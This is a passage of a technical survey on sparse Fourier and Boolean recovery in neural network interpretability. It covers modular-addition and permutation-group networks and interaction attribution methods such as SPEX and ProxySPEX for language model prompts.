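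A year later, Kang and colleagues wrote in *SPEX* that the earlier algorithm fails in practice because the AND basis amplifies noise, and they switched to the parity basis. Small coefficients also act like noise, so this matters even when forward passes are repeatable. The sensitivity to noise comes from searching for coefficients in the AND basis, so a researcher can still convert a finished parity surrogate into AND coefficients, provided its terms involve few variables.

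### Recovery in other non-orthogonal bases

*Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (Wendler, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2020) gives a recovery algorithm for the swapped AND basis from the table above. It applies to functions on sets, such as the value of a collection of goods. Each basis function equals 1 when all the items in some group are absent. This suits goods that can replace one another, because the value of owning at least one of them is an OR.

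Their algorithm starts with every variable off and frees one variable at a time. While the other variables stay off, the probes show only sums of coefficients. Freeing a variable splits each sum into two, and solving a small system of linear equations gives the values of the new sums. The algorithm drops every sum that equals zero and continues with the rest. For $k$ non-zero coefficients, it takes at most $nk - k\log_2 k + k$ probes.

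The algorithm splits groups as Goldreich–Levin does, but it sums the coefficients themselves instead of their squares, so they can cancel. The OR function, for example, has coefficients 1 and −1. With every variable off, their sum is zero, and the algorithm would stop before finding either. Starting with one variable already free avoids this. Wendler and colleagues prove that exact cancellation has probability zero when coefficients are drawn from continuous distributions, but it occurs in functions that count the edges cut in a graph. A second version of the algorithm applies random weights to prevent most cancellations, but needs up to $n+1$ probes for each reading.

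One comparison of the bases used functions that score the placement of sensors in a water network. With 50 possible sensors, the algorithm recovered the function exactly with about 10,000 probes and 648 coefficients. A binning method in the parity basis used 2.1 million probes, found 1,380 coefficients and left an error of 0.17%. The two methods differ in more than their basis, so the 200-fold gap in probes overstates the effect of the basis alone. With 20 sensors, few enough to compute every coefficient, the 512 largest parity coefficients were enough to reduce the error to 0.014%. Both errors are relative to the function's overall size, including its mean, so they are smaller than the equivalent shortfall in R².

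In simulated auctions of 98 goods, bidders with local or regional interests had roughly half as many coefficients in the new basis as in the parity basis. For national bidders, no method achieved exact recovery in either basis. The parity method returned an average of 4,170 coefficients and still had an error of 27%. Wendler and colleagues conclude that these bidders have no sparse representation, but they tested only two bases.

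Wendler and colleagues note that the standard conditions for compressed sensing don't hold for non-orthogonal bases, so the lasso has no guarantee of recovery or of robustness to noise.

### Choices that come before the basis

Before choosing a basis, the researcher has to decide what the variables are. The integer *a* and its bits describe the same inputs, but the cosine is sparse only as a function of the integer. In a text, the variables might be words or sentences. When Kang and colleagues treated whole sentences as variables in a multiple-choice task, interactions added little, probably because one sentence usually contained the entire answer. Treating that sentence as a single variable hid the interactions among its words. A sparse result can therefore mean that the variables are too coarse to reveal the structure.

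The target function also depends on whether turning a word "off" means deleting it, replacing it with a mask token or averaging over likely substitutes. For example, a unit might multiply two numbers, both equal to 3 on the input of interest. If "off" means replacing a number with 0, its outputs for the four on/off combinations are 0, 0, 0 and 9, which is a pure interaction with an AND coefficient of 9. If "off" means replacing a number with 1, the outputs are 1, 3, 3 and 9, so each number has an effect of 2 by itself and the interaction is 4.

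The last choice is the distribution over inputs. Suppose the researcher keeps each word independently with probability 0.9 to make the texts more natural. Each variable then has a mean of 0.8, and the parity functions are no longer orthogonal. For a neuron that computes x₁, the usual average of $f(x)\chi_S(x)$ gives 0.8 for the subset {x₁, x₂}, although the true coefficient is 0. The same error occurs for x₁ paired with any other word, so a function with one term appears to have a hundred or more terms.

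Replacing each $x_i$ with $(x_i - 0.8)/0.6$, which has mean 0 and variance 1 under the new distribution, makes the products orthogonal again, but it also changes which functions are sparse. A parity of ten words, which was a single term in the original basis, now has 1,024 terms. The AND of ten words still has 1,024 coefficients, but they are no longer equal. The 55 terms of degree 1 and 2 now account for 89% of the AND's variance, compared with 5% when each word has an even chance of staying. In ordinary text, words also depend on one another, so even the rescaled products aren't orthogonal.

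## Networks small enough to probe on every input

A network that adds two numbers modulo 113 has only 12,769 inputs. A researcher can record every activation on every input and test a proposed basis against the complete table, with no sampling error. Small networks are therefore the control case for sparse recovery. The tables strongly support the cyclic Fourier basis for modular addition, but two research teams that studied complete tables for networks that multiply permutations disagreed about the basis.

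### Addition modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons on 30% of the pairs (*a*, *b*). The model soon memorised those pairs, but learned to answer the others only after about 10,000 passes over the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

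The team then ran the trained network on all pairs and expanded its outputs in a two-dimensional Fourier basis. The basis for one number has a constant plus a cosine and a sine at each of 56 frequencies, $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Multiplying each of these 113 functions of $a$ by each of the 113 functions of $b$ gives 12,769 products, as many as there are inputs.

Only twenty of the products had a significant weight in the logits. Each combines a sine or cosine of *a* with a sine or cosine of *b* at the same frequency, and only the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 occur. Nanda and colleagues concluded that, with $u = w_k a$ and $v = w_k b$, the network uses the identity

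$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u\,\cos v - \sin u\,\sin v$$

and its counterpart for sines, and then gives each possible answer *c* a logit close to a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the five frequencies. All five cosines equal 1 when *c* is correct. For any other *c*, they partly cancel.

Nanda and colleagues had four lines of evidence. First, the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input numbers), the attention patterns and the neurons all vary periodically with the inputs. Second, in the weights, ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, reproduce the matrix from neurons to logits with an error below 0.55% of its norm. Along each direction, a single term in *a* + *b* explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' combined activations. Third, for 433 of the 512 neurons, a degree-two polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of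 the variance.

The fourth was a set of ablations, in which they replaced or deleted parts of the computation:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the terms in *a* + *b* in the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
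| Delete those ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing uniformly would give a loss of about 4.7. Deleting any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. These ablations are stronger evidence than a good fit because they show that the network's performance depends on the terms the surrogate keeps and that the rest is mostly noise.

The sparsity developed during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network fitted its training pairs without using the key frequencies. It formed the Fourier mechanism over the next 8,000 passes, and its weights became much sparser in the Fourier basis only between passes 9,400 and 14,000. Sparse recovery on an early version of the network would probably have failed, even though that version fitted its training pairs perfectly. The researchers could track the mechanism's growth because they already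 knew the final frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that such progress measures typically come from analysing the finished network first and then earlier checkpoints.

### One neuron in nine coefficients

An idealised neuron shows why so few terms are enough. Again let $u = w_k a$ and $v = w_k b$, and suppose the neuron computes ReLU(cos *u* + cos *v*). As in the two-input AND neuron, the ReLU creates product terms. Over all pairs, the variance divides up roughly as follows:

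| Terms | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| cos *u* and cos *v* | 74.5% |
| cos(*u* + *v*) | 10.9% |
| cos(*u* − *v*) | 10.9% |
| cos 2*u* and cos 2*v* | 2.4% |
| All others | 1.4% |

Nine basis functions cover the first three rows: the constant, the sine and cosine of *u*, the sine and cosine of *v*, and the four products of a *u* term and a *v* term. Together they explain 96% of the variance.

The only term that helps with addition, cos(*u* + *v*), accounts for 11% of the variance. A surrogate without interactions would have an R² of about 74% but contain no information about the sum. Real networks have similar proportions. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found that terms in *a* + *b* made up 12% of the neurons' variance in networks without attention trained on the same task. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) defines this kind of share as the Fourier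 fraction. Calculating it requires the complete table, because one averages each neuron's activation over all pairs with the same sum and compares the variance of those averages with the total variance.

### What sparse recovery would have saved

A network this small can be run on every input, so this calculation only illustrates how sampling could save forward passes. If we know a neuron's frequency, only the coefficients of nine functions are unknown. If those functions can explain 85% of the neuron's variance, a least-squares fit to 100 random pairs would reach an R² of about 83% on new pairs.

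If we don't know the frequency, we can fit the same 100 readings at each of the 56 candidate frequencies. A wrong frequency would explain about 8% of the variance by chance, and the best of the 55 wrong ones would rarely exceed 25%, so the right one would stand out. The same forward passes give readings for all 512 neurons, so we need 100 probes instead of 12,769.

Most of the saving comes from assuming that each neuron uses a single frequency, the same for *a* and *b*. Without this assumption, all 12,769 products are candidates. The compressed-sensing formula then gives about 340 probes times an unspecified constant, which could cancel much of the saving.

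The larger assumption is that the inputs lie on a cycle in their usual order. The network receives each number as a separate token, with no indication that 5 comes between 4 and 6. If we shuffled the labels, the table would contain the same activations but the waves would disappear. Multiplication modulo 113 needs a different order. Arranging the non-zero numbers as successive powers of 3 (1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17 and so on) turns multiplication into addition on a cycle. The researchers could tell from the task which order to try, but we don't have that guidance for a neuron in a language model.

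A further limit is that recovery would also return nine coefficients for each of the 79 neurons below the 85% threshold, and only fresh probes would show how poor the fit was.

### What later studies confirmed and revised

Later studies found the Fourier pattern in quite different models. *Assign and Add* (2026), a study of compositional arithmetic, found a neuron whose input over all pairs almost perfectly matches a predicted wave of frequency 11. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image generator to draw the sum of two numbers, *a* and *b*, given as pictures. The attention output contained separate waves for *a* and *b*, and the next layer contained the products of those waves.

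The number of frequencies varies more than the 2023 result suggested. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23. Each neuron's weights followed a single frequency, but together the neurons used all 11 available frequencies. He and colleagues propose that frequencies compete within each neuron and that the random starting weights determine which one wins.

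McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that one-layer networks without trainable embeddings learn about *n*/2 frequencies, where *n* is the modulus. With trainable embeddings or a second layer, the number falls and grows like log *n*. The team can't explain this drop, but they proved that so few frequencies are enough. In their model, each answer's logit is the sum of $m$ cosines with random frequencies. For *n* = 113, six frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the correct logit exceeds every other by more than 0.1*m*. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies.

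McCracken and colleagues also found exceptions to the single-frequency rule. Some neurons in narrow networks have a noticeable second frequency. Occasionally, a neuron in a very wide network uses half of a whole-number frequency, so its wave doesn't repeat every *n* steps and has many nonzero coefficients in the cyclic basis. In transformers with several layers, neurons after the first layer can combine waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, so a fit that uses only one of these forms doesn't preserve the network's accuracy.

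Training can also impose sparsity. In *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani penalised the absolute values of the embeddings' Fourier coefficients, much as the lasso does, and trained models up to three times faster. Models that learned both addition and subtraction used the same frequencies for both. Models that learned both addition and multiplication mixed the two operations' frequencies in the same embedding dimensions, unless the researchers applied the penalty to separate groups of dimensions.

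### The clock and the pizza

Finding the right basis may not reveal the network's algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with a constant attention weight for every position. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles but combined them differently.

The transformer with ordinary attention used what Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. It adds the two angles, as when working out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1, and this requires multiplying functions of *a* by functions of *b*. The transformer with constant attention used the pizza algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle. For a given sum, all the midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line, and absolute values are enough for that.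 For a single frequency $w$, the logits are proportional to

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{pizza: } \Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is close to zero when *a* and *b* are almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is near the centre and does not clearly define a line. The constant-attention network was right on only 32.8% of pairs with one circle, but on 91.4% with three circles, which have different opposite pairs.

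Both formulas are sparse in the same Fourier basis. Expanding the absolute value in the pizza formula shows that the clock term accounts for 81% of the variance in the pizza logits. Another 18% comes from $\cos(w(2a-c))$ and $\cos(w(2b-c))$, which each depend on only one of the two inputs, at double the frequency. A researcher who kept only the largest term would therefore get the same surrogate for both networks. When one circle was isolated at a time, the clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the constant-attention network's actual logits, and the pizza formula explained about 99%. For the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, clock terms explained 95% of the variance, more than the 81% possible if its logits followed the pizza formula.

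The pizza formula also follows from the idealised neuron. He and colleagues found that if a neuron's input wave has phase φ, its output wave has phase 2φ, and that the phases of neurons sharing a frequency are spread evenly around the circle. Each neuron then contributes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(wa+\varphi)+\cos(wb+\varphi)\big)\,\cos(wc+2\varphi).$$

In the sum over many neurons, every term that still depends on φ averages out, including the large terms in *a* alone and *b* alone, which leaves exactly a multiple of the pizza formula. The double-frequency terms made up only 2.4% of the neuron's variance, but they survive and make up 18% of the variance in the logits. Dropping small coefficients from each neuron can therefore remove what distinguishes two algorithms, even when every neuron's surrogate has a high R².

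Zhong and colleagues also compared how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of *a* and in that of *b*. The two responses had a similarity of 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network. This test uses the network's response to vectors that don't correspond to any input number, so it can't be done with the table of activations alone.

Later papers have questioned how different the algorithms are. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that both compute the same map from a pair of circles to one circle, through different intermediate steps. Whether they count as one algorithm or two depends on how detailed the description is.

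### Networks that multiply permutations

A group operation is a rule for combining two elements of a set, with an identity element and a way to undo every combination. Addition modulo *n* is one example. Another is applying two permutations (rearrangements) of five objects in sequence. Five objects have 120 permutations, so a network that learns to combine two of them has 14,400 possible inputs.

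Chughtai and colleagues looked for a generalisation of the Fourier basis. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations whose entries are the sines and cosines of the Fourier basis. A finite group has finitely many irreducible representations, which cannot be split into smaller ones, and their matrix entries form a basis for functions on the group.

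They proposed that the network looks up matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and scores each answer *c* by comparing the product with the matrix for *c*. In their main network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. One was the sign, which is +1 if a permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The other was the standard representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices. Deleting the standard representation's product terms from the neurons raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55.

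In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and noticed that each neuron's input took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of a subgroup. A subgroup is a part of the group closed under the operation, such as all permutations that leave object 1 in place, and a coset is that subgroup multiplied by a fixed element. They checked every neuron against every subgroup of its group, 156 for permutations of five objects and 1,455 for six. Across 228 networks, more than 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most hardly varied within them.

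In one typical neuron, each of the two permutations contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where it moves a particular object. The contributions cancel if and only if the combined permutation sends that object to a particular place. The ReLU outputs zero for negative totals too, so a zero output does not show that the contributions cancelled. A second neuron with the opposite signs distinguishes the two cases, and together the pair computes an absolute value. Consistent with this, replacing every ReLU with an absolute value lowered the loss further, which Stander and colleagues say the matrix account does not predict.

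The complete table did not settle the dispute because the same neuron can be sparse in both descriptions. The five values above sum to zero, and any function of where a permutation sends one object lies entirely within the standard representation if its values sum to zero. In Chughtai and colleagues' account, the neuron uses one representation, and in Stander and colleagues' account, it uses the cosets of one subgroup. Both descriptions reproduce its input exactly on all 14,400 pairs. This overlap also explains why the logits correlate with the matrix account's predictions even if the network is counting shared cosets.

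Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, apart from the 1 × 1 sign matrices. Chughtai and colleagues, however, had extracted the 4 × 4 product matrices from the neurons with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. Both findings can be right, because recovering a matrix from the activations does not show that the network multiplies it by other matrices.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that explains both observations. The standard representation acts on five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and each permutation reorders these vectors. The neurons' weights come from projecting such a set onto a line. Wu and colleagues prove that a function of one permutation has this form exactly when it uses a single irreducible representation and is constant on cosets.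 Each earlier team had therefore identified one of these two properties.

Networks learn the standard representation much more often than the group's other irreducible representation with 4 × 4 matrices. The combined account explains this pattern, though neither property does alone. The smallest set for the standard representation has five vectors, while the other's has ten. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so it needs 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other.

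McCracken and colleagues extend the coset description to modular addition. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 takes only six values, so it is constant on exact cosets. Modulo 67 has no such cosets, so McCracken and colleagues use the term "approximate coset" for a group of inputs on which the wave takes similar values. Networks trained modulo 66 favoured frequencies with exact cosets. But an approximate coset can be an arc of any length on a suitably ordered circle, so almost any wave that passes through a ReLU fits the definition. The agreement across architectures is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

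### Proofs of accuracy from weights

Wu and colleagues tested the rival explanations by converting them into proofs of accuracy, the approach Gross and colleagues used on networks that find the largest of four integers. Any proof shorter than brute force must rely on an explanation, so an explanation can be judged by how much computation it saves and how much accuracy it can still guarantee.

For the vector-set explanation, the method has four steps:

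1. Build an idealised network from the explanation and the trained weights.
2. Calculate the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer. Its symmetry makes this margin the same for every input, so one forward pass is enough.
3. Bound how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones on each input.
4. Count the inputs on which the margin exceeds that bound. The real network must be right on all of them.

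On 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects, brute force took an average of 2.20 seconds and the shorter proof took 0.75 seconds. The shorter proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half. Many of the failures had a visible cause, such as missing pairs of vectors. For the 55 networks without these known causes of failure, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0% for every network.

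A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, because the proof covers every input and every deviation from the idealised network. A guarantee of zero is weaker evidence against an explanation, because some of the proof's approximations may be too pessimistic, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge about the coset proof. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not hold. The results pointed in the same direction, so passing those interventions had been only weak evidence for cosets.

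A few thousand random probes would be enough to measure accuracy, so the proofs are useful mainly for testing the explanation. The computation they require grows with the square of the group's size, compared with the cube for brute force, so they would save more computation on larger groups, but someone first has to find an explanation that fits.

### Reading Boolean formulas from weights

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) also uses the weights, but looks for logical formulas in them. It studies feature channel coding, in which combinatorial patterns in the weights encode features and the logic that connects them.

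The thirty-variable AND neuron looks silent under random probes, but its thirty weights of 1 and threshold of 29 identify the function immediately. This is easy because the neuron receives the inputs directly. A neuron in a deeper layer receives the outputs of other neurons, each of which may carry several features at once, and the researcher has to separate those features before the weights have a logical meaning. The 2025 paper includes single-layer networks with several outputs, and offers a formal model and first steps towards separating the features in multi-layer networks.

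The paper also suggests, as a speculation, that "soft" Boolean formulas, which hold only approximately, are central to many, but not all, of the more complex computations in neural networks. This is another guess about the basis, one that favours logical operations such as AND. Such a basis clearly doesn't suit the modular addition networks, whose activations are smooth waves with no short Boolean description in terms of the input tokens.

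## Masking parts of the input to a language model

A 100-word prompt can be masked in too many ways for researchers to tabulate a language model's response to each one, which they could do for the inputs to the modular addition networks. The algorithms SPEX and ProxySPEX apply sparse recovery to prompts of this length and longer, but researchers can check the results only on a sample of masks.

The researcher starts with one prompt, divides it into *n* words, sentences or image patches, and keeps or masks each one. To mask a word, the researcher replaces it with a placeholder, such as the token that stands for an unknown word. Each masked prompt then has to yield a single number. For a classifier, this is the logit of one class. For a model that writes answers, Kang and colleagues in *SPEX* first record the answer $y$ to the complete prompt. They then measure how probable the model finds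 the same answer when parts of the prompt are missing:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log p\big(y_l \mid \text{masked prompt},\, y_1,\dots,y_{l-1}\big),$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in the answer. This is the negative log-perplexity. One forward pass on the masked prompt followed by the original answer gives all $L$ probabilities, so each mask still costs one probe. The number doesn't show what the model would have answered instead.

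These studies measure outputs, so their results don't directly describe any hidden neuron. Both algorithms need only one number per mask, so they would run unchanged on a neuron's activation recorded in the same forward passes. They also set all their masks before the first measurement, so one set of forward passes would serve every neuron in the model. But a neuron has a separate activation at each token position, so a researcher would have to pick one position or combine the activations, for example by taking the largest.

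Evidence that outputs are sparse doesn't carry over to neurons. Apart from a final rescaling, a logit is a weighted sum of the values in the last layer, so each of its parity coefficients is the same weighted sum of those values' coefficients. Two neurons can both respond strongly to an interaction, but their contributions to the logit can cancel, leaving its coefficient for that interaction near zero.

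### Scores for single words and lists of interactions

Most older methods give each word one score. LIME fits a sparse linear model to the readings, giving more weight to masks that leave most of the text in place. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It restores the masked words one at a time in random order, records how much each word changes the output, and averages each word's change over all orders.

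Kang and colleagues use the phrase "never fails to impress" to show what such scores miss. Suppose the sentiment score is 0 without "never" and "fails", −1 with either word alone, and +1 with both. Restoring "never" changes the score by −1 if it is restored first and by +2 if it is restored second, so its SHAP value is the average, +0.5. The value for "fails" is the same. Both words therefore look mildly positive, although either one alone makes the score negative.

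In the parity basis, with +1 for a word that stays, the same score is

$$-\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 x_{\text{never}} + \tfrac14 x_{\text{fails}} + \tfrac34 x_{\text{never}}\,x_{\text{fails}}.$$

The interaction accounts for 9/11 of the variance, or 82%. The best surrogate without it has an R² of 18%, and a surrogate that adds up the SHAP values has an R² of −64%. SHAP values must sum to the difference between the values for the complete and the fully masked text, which makes them poor predictors for partially masked texts.

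Interaction indices extend these scores to groups of words. Faith-Banzhaf fits a weighted sum of AND functions up to a chosen degree and counts all masks equally. Faith-Shap fits the same kind of sum but gives more weight to masks that remove very few or nearly all of the words. SHAP-IQ estimates several such indices from a single sample of masks, which it reweights for each interaction. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes SHAP-IQ as fast but inaccurate, and says the regression methods are accurate but need impractically many samples.

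All of these methods list every interaction up to the chosen degree. With 20 words there are 6,196 terms of degree at most 4, and with 100 words about 4.1 million. Benchmarks for interaction indices therefore stopped at around 20 inputs. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, fourth-degree indices were feasible only up to 15 inputs, third-degree up to 31 and second-degree up to 63.

### SPEX

SPEX avoids the list by using the bins and coded shifts described earlier. Kang and colleagues chose three random subspaces of 2⁸ = 256 masks each, and a BCH code with $t = 5$, which suits interactions of up to five words. They approximate the number of probes as

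$$3 \times 2^8 \times 5 \times \log_2 n,$$

which is about 25,500 for 100 words. The actual number is higher because BCH codes come in fixed lengths. A code of length 255 uses 40 shifts and leaves room for 215 words, so every text of 93 to 215 words takes 41 sets of masks, including the unshifted one. With 768 masks per set, that is 31,488 probes. A text of 1,000 words takes 43,008, only 37% more.

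The many small coefficients in each bin add noise that makes decoding hard. Kang and colleagues report that SPRIGHT in its original form failed on every problem they tried. SPEX adds a decoder that accounts for how clear each sign is. If a bin doesn't decode at first, the decoder reverses the most doubtful signs and tries again. It accepts a subset of words only if that subset belongs in the bin and its predicted pattern of signs has a correlation above 0.9 with the readings. Kang and colleagues leave the theoretical analysis of these changes to future work, so the support for SPEX is experimental.

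They tested it on three tasks. One was sentiment classification of 160 film reviews with DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT. The others used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 100 examples each from two sets of questions. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the inputs were sentences. DROP questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph, and the inputs were words. Faithfulness (R²) on 10,000 random masks per text came out as follows:

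| Task and length | SPEX | LIME | Faith-Banzhaf at its highest feasible degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 (degree 3) |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 (degree 2) |
| Reviews, 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | not feasible |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | not feasible |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 (degree 2) |
| DROP, 64–127 words | 0.51 | 0.30 | not feasible |
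| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | not feasible |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.72 (degree 3) |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.59 (degree 2) |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | not feasible |

SPEX's advantage is that it works on long inputs. On inputs short enough to list all interactions, methods that did so performed about as well as SPEX, and slightly better on HotpotQA. Kang and colleagues themselves suggest fitting a lasso to a full list of low-degree parity functions when the text is short. On inputs too long to list all interactions, SPEX beat LIME by 0.05 to 0.24.

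The sparsity assumption fits the film reviews much better than the question-answering tasks. On DROP and the longer HotpotQA examples, a third to a half of the variance remains unexplained. This variance may be spread over very many small coefficients or come from large ones that SPEX failed to decode, and R² can't show which.

The size of the surrogates is also hard to interpret. They had 118 terms on average for reviews of 64 to 127 words, but only 82 for reviews of more than 1,000 words. This is more likely because the same 768 bins hold more small coefficients, which hide some of the larger ones, than because longer reviews have simpler effects on the model.

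*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) gives separate evidence of sparsity. It reports the interactions that several language models encode on 20 randomly chosen inputs, scaled so that the largest has size 1. A few are large and the vast majority are close to zero. A sparse surrogate could still be poor, since thousands of terms near zero can add up.

### The prompt is only one of the masks

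R² measures a surrogate's average fit over random masks, almost all of which remove about half of the words. The complete prompt is only one of the 2ⁿ masks, so a surrogate can have a high R² and still be wrong about the prompt being investigated.

Kang and colleagues' removal test measures something closer to what a user wants to know. They start with the complete text, use the surrogate to choose the three to seven parts whose removal should change the output most, then remove them and measure how much the output changes. On inputs of 64 to 127 parts, removing the parts SPEX chose changed the output more than removing those chosen by the single-word methods. On inputs of 32 to 63 parts, SPEX did about as well as the second-degree indices on reviews and better on DROP and HotpotQA.

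On the longer reviews, removing the chosen words changed the logit by more than its original value. But on DROP and HotpotQA, removing the chosen parts changed the score by only around 1% of its original value or less, whichever method chose them. When effects are this small, ranking them better doesn't show that SPEX had found what the answer depends on.

### Half-masked text and ordinary text

With so many words missing, the coefficients may describe how a model responds to damaged text. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) lists weaknesses of several masking methods. Filling image patches with zeros or an average value adds black or grey spots. Blurring patches, as Kang and colleagues did in their image example, removes fine detail but leaves coarse shapes. For text, the 2026 paper claims that a mask token cancels a word's meaning without introducing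 anything unusual. This is plausible for a single word in a sentence but much less so for 50 words out of 100, even in a model that was trained on some mask tokens.

The most direct answer to this objection is to test an interaction on unmasked text. Kang and colleagues altered the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people and pulling the lever has no benefit. GPT-4o mini still gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. SHAP pointed to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful four-way interaction between those occurrences, "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

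In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler and colleagues rewrote the prompt. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. Every version of the prompt was made of complete sentences, so the result can't be a by-product of masking. However, the test covered only one prompt, and the successful rewrite changed twice as many words as the unsuccessful one. Replacing four other words would have been a useful control.

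A second check used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which answered the same puzzle correctly in only 11.8% of 1,000 attempts. SPEX gave negative effects to many words in the last sentence, which warns that pulling the lever may cause physical strain. That warning should have made the right answer easier, because it is another reason not to pull the lever. When Kang and colleagues deleted the sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%.

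### Comparison with human annotations

HotpotQA comes with human annotations of the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues took the ten largest interactions for each question and calculated what share of each interaction's sentences the annotators had marked:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{|S^* \cap S_i|}{|S_i|},$$

where $S^*$ is the set of marked sentences and $S_i$ is the $i$-th largest interaction. SPEX beat third-degree Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf by six to nine percentage points at each of three budgets, from 1,344 to 21,504 probes. In one example with 128 sentences, its largest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

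The recovery rates were low, at roughly 30% or less. Three marked sentences have only seven non-empty subsets, so ten interactions can't all consist of marked sentences, but the highest possible score is still about 93%. The annotators considered most of the sentences in SPEX's largest interactions unnecessary.

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, question the comparison. They point out that the annotators marked a flat set of text, whereas SPEX returns combinations, so an overlap between the two doesn't confirm that the combinations are right. They also find the interactions hard for researchers to interpret. Their framework grades interpretation methods on five tiers of evidence, from basic accuracy to experiments that confirm a method's predictions. They judge that SPEX partly meets three tiers and doesn't address the other two, which concern consistent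 understanding among different users and external validation. Yu is also a co-author of both SPEX and ProxySPEX.

Another reason for caution is that the annotations record what a person needs to answer the question, whereas a model may take a shortcut. If the model guesses from one sentence, a perfectly faithful explanation of its answer would score badly.

### Large interactions and their subsets

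Tens of thousands of forward passes for one prompt are too expensive for many large models. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler and colleagues reduce the number by relying on a further regularity. When the coefficient of an interaction is large, the coefficients of its subsets are usually large too. They call this structure hierarchical and measure it with the direct subset rate. If $\mathcal F_k$ contains the subsets with the $k$ largest coefficients, the rate is

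$$\mathrm{DSR} = \frac1k\sum_{S\in\mathcal F_k}\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\mathbf 1\big[S\setminus\{i\}\in\mathcal F_k\big],$$

with a value of 1 for the empty set. For each large interaction, the formula removes one variable at a time and counts how often the remaining subset is also on the list.

An AND of three inputs has a rate of 100%, because all eight of its coefficients are equal. A majority vote among three inputs has a rate of 0%, because its expansion lacks the constant and all the pairs. Butler and colleagues found rates above 80% for every list length they tried, using 20 samples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task.

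They obtained the coefficients by running SPEX until its R² exceeded 0.9, so this evidence depends on how accurately SPEX recovers them. SPEX doesn't assume a hierarchy, since it decodes each subset separately, but it finds small subsets more easily. With $t = 5$, its basic decoder tolerates four wrong signs for a single word and none for a group of five. It is therefore most likely to miss isolated five-way interactions, which would lower the rate if it found them.

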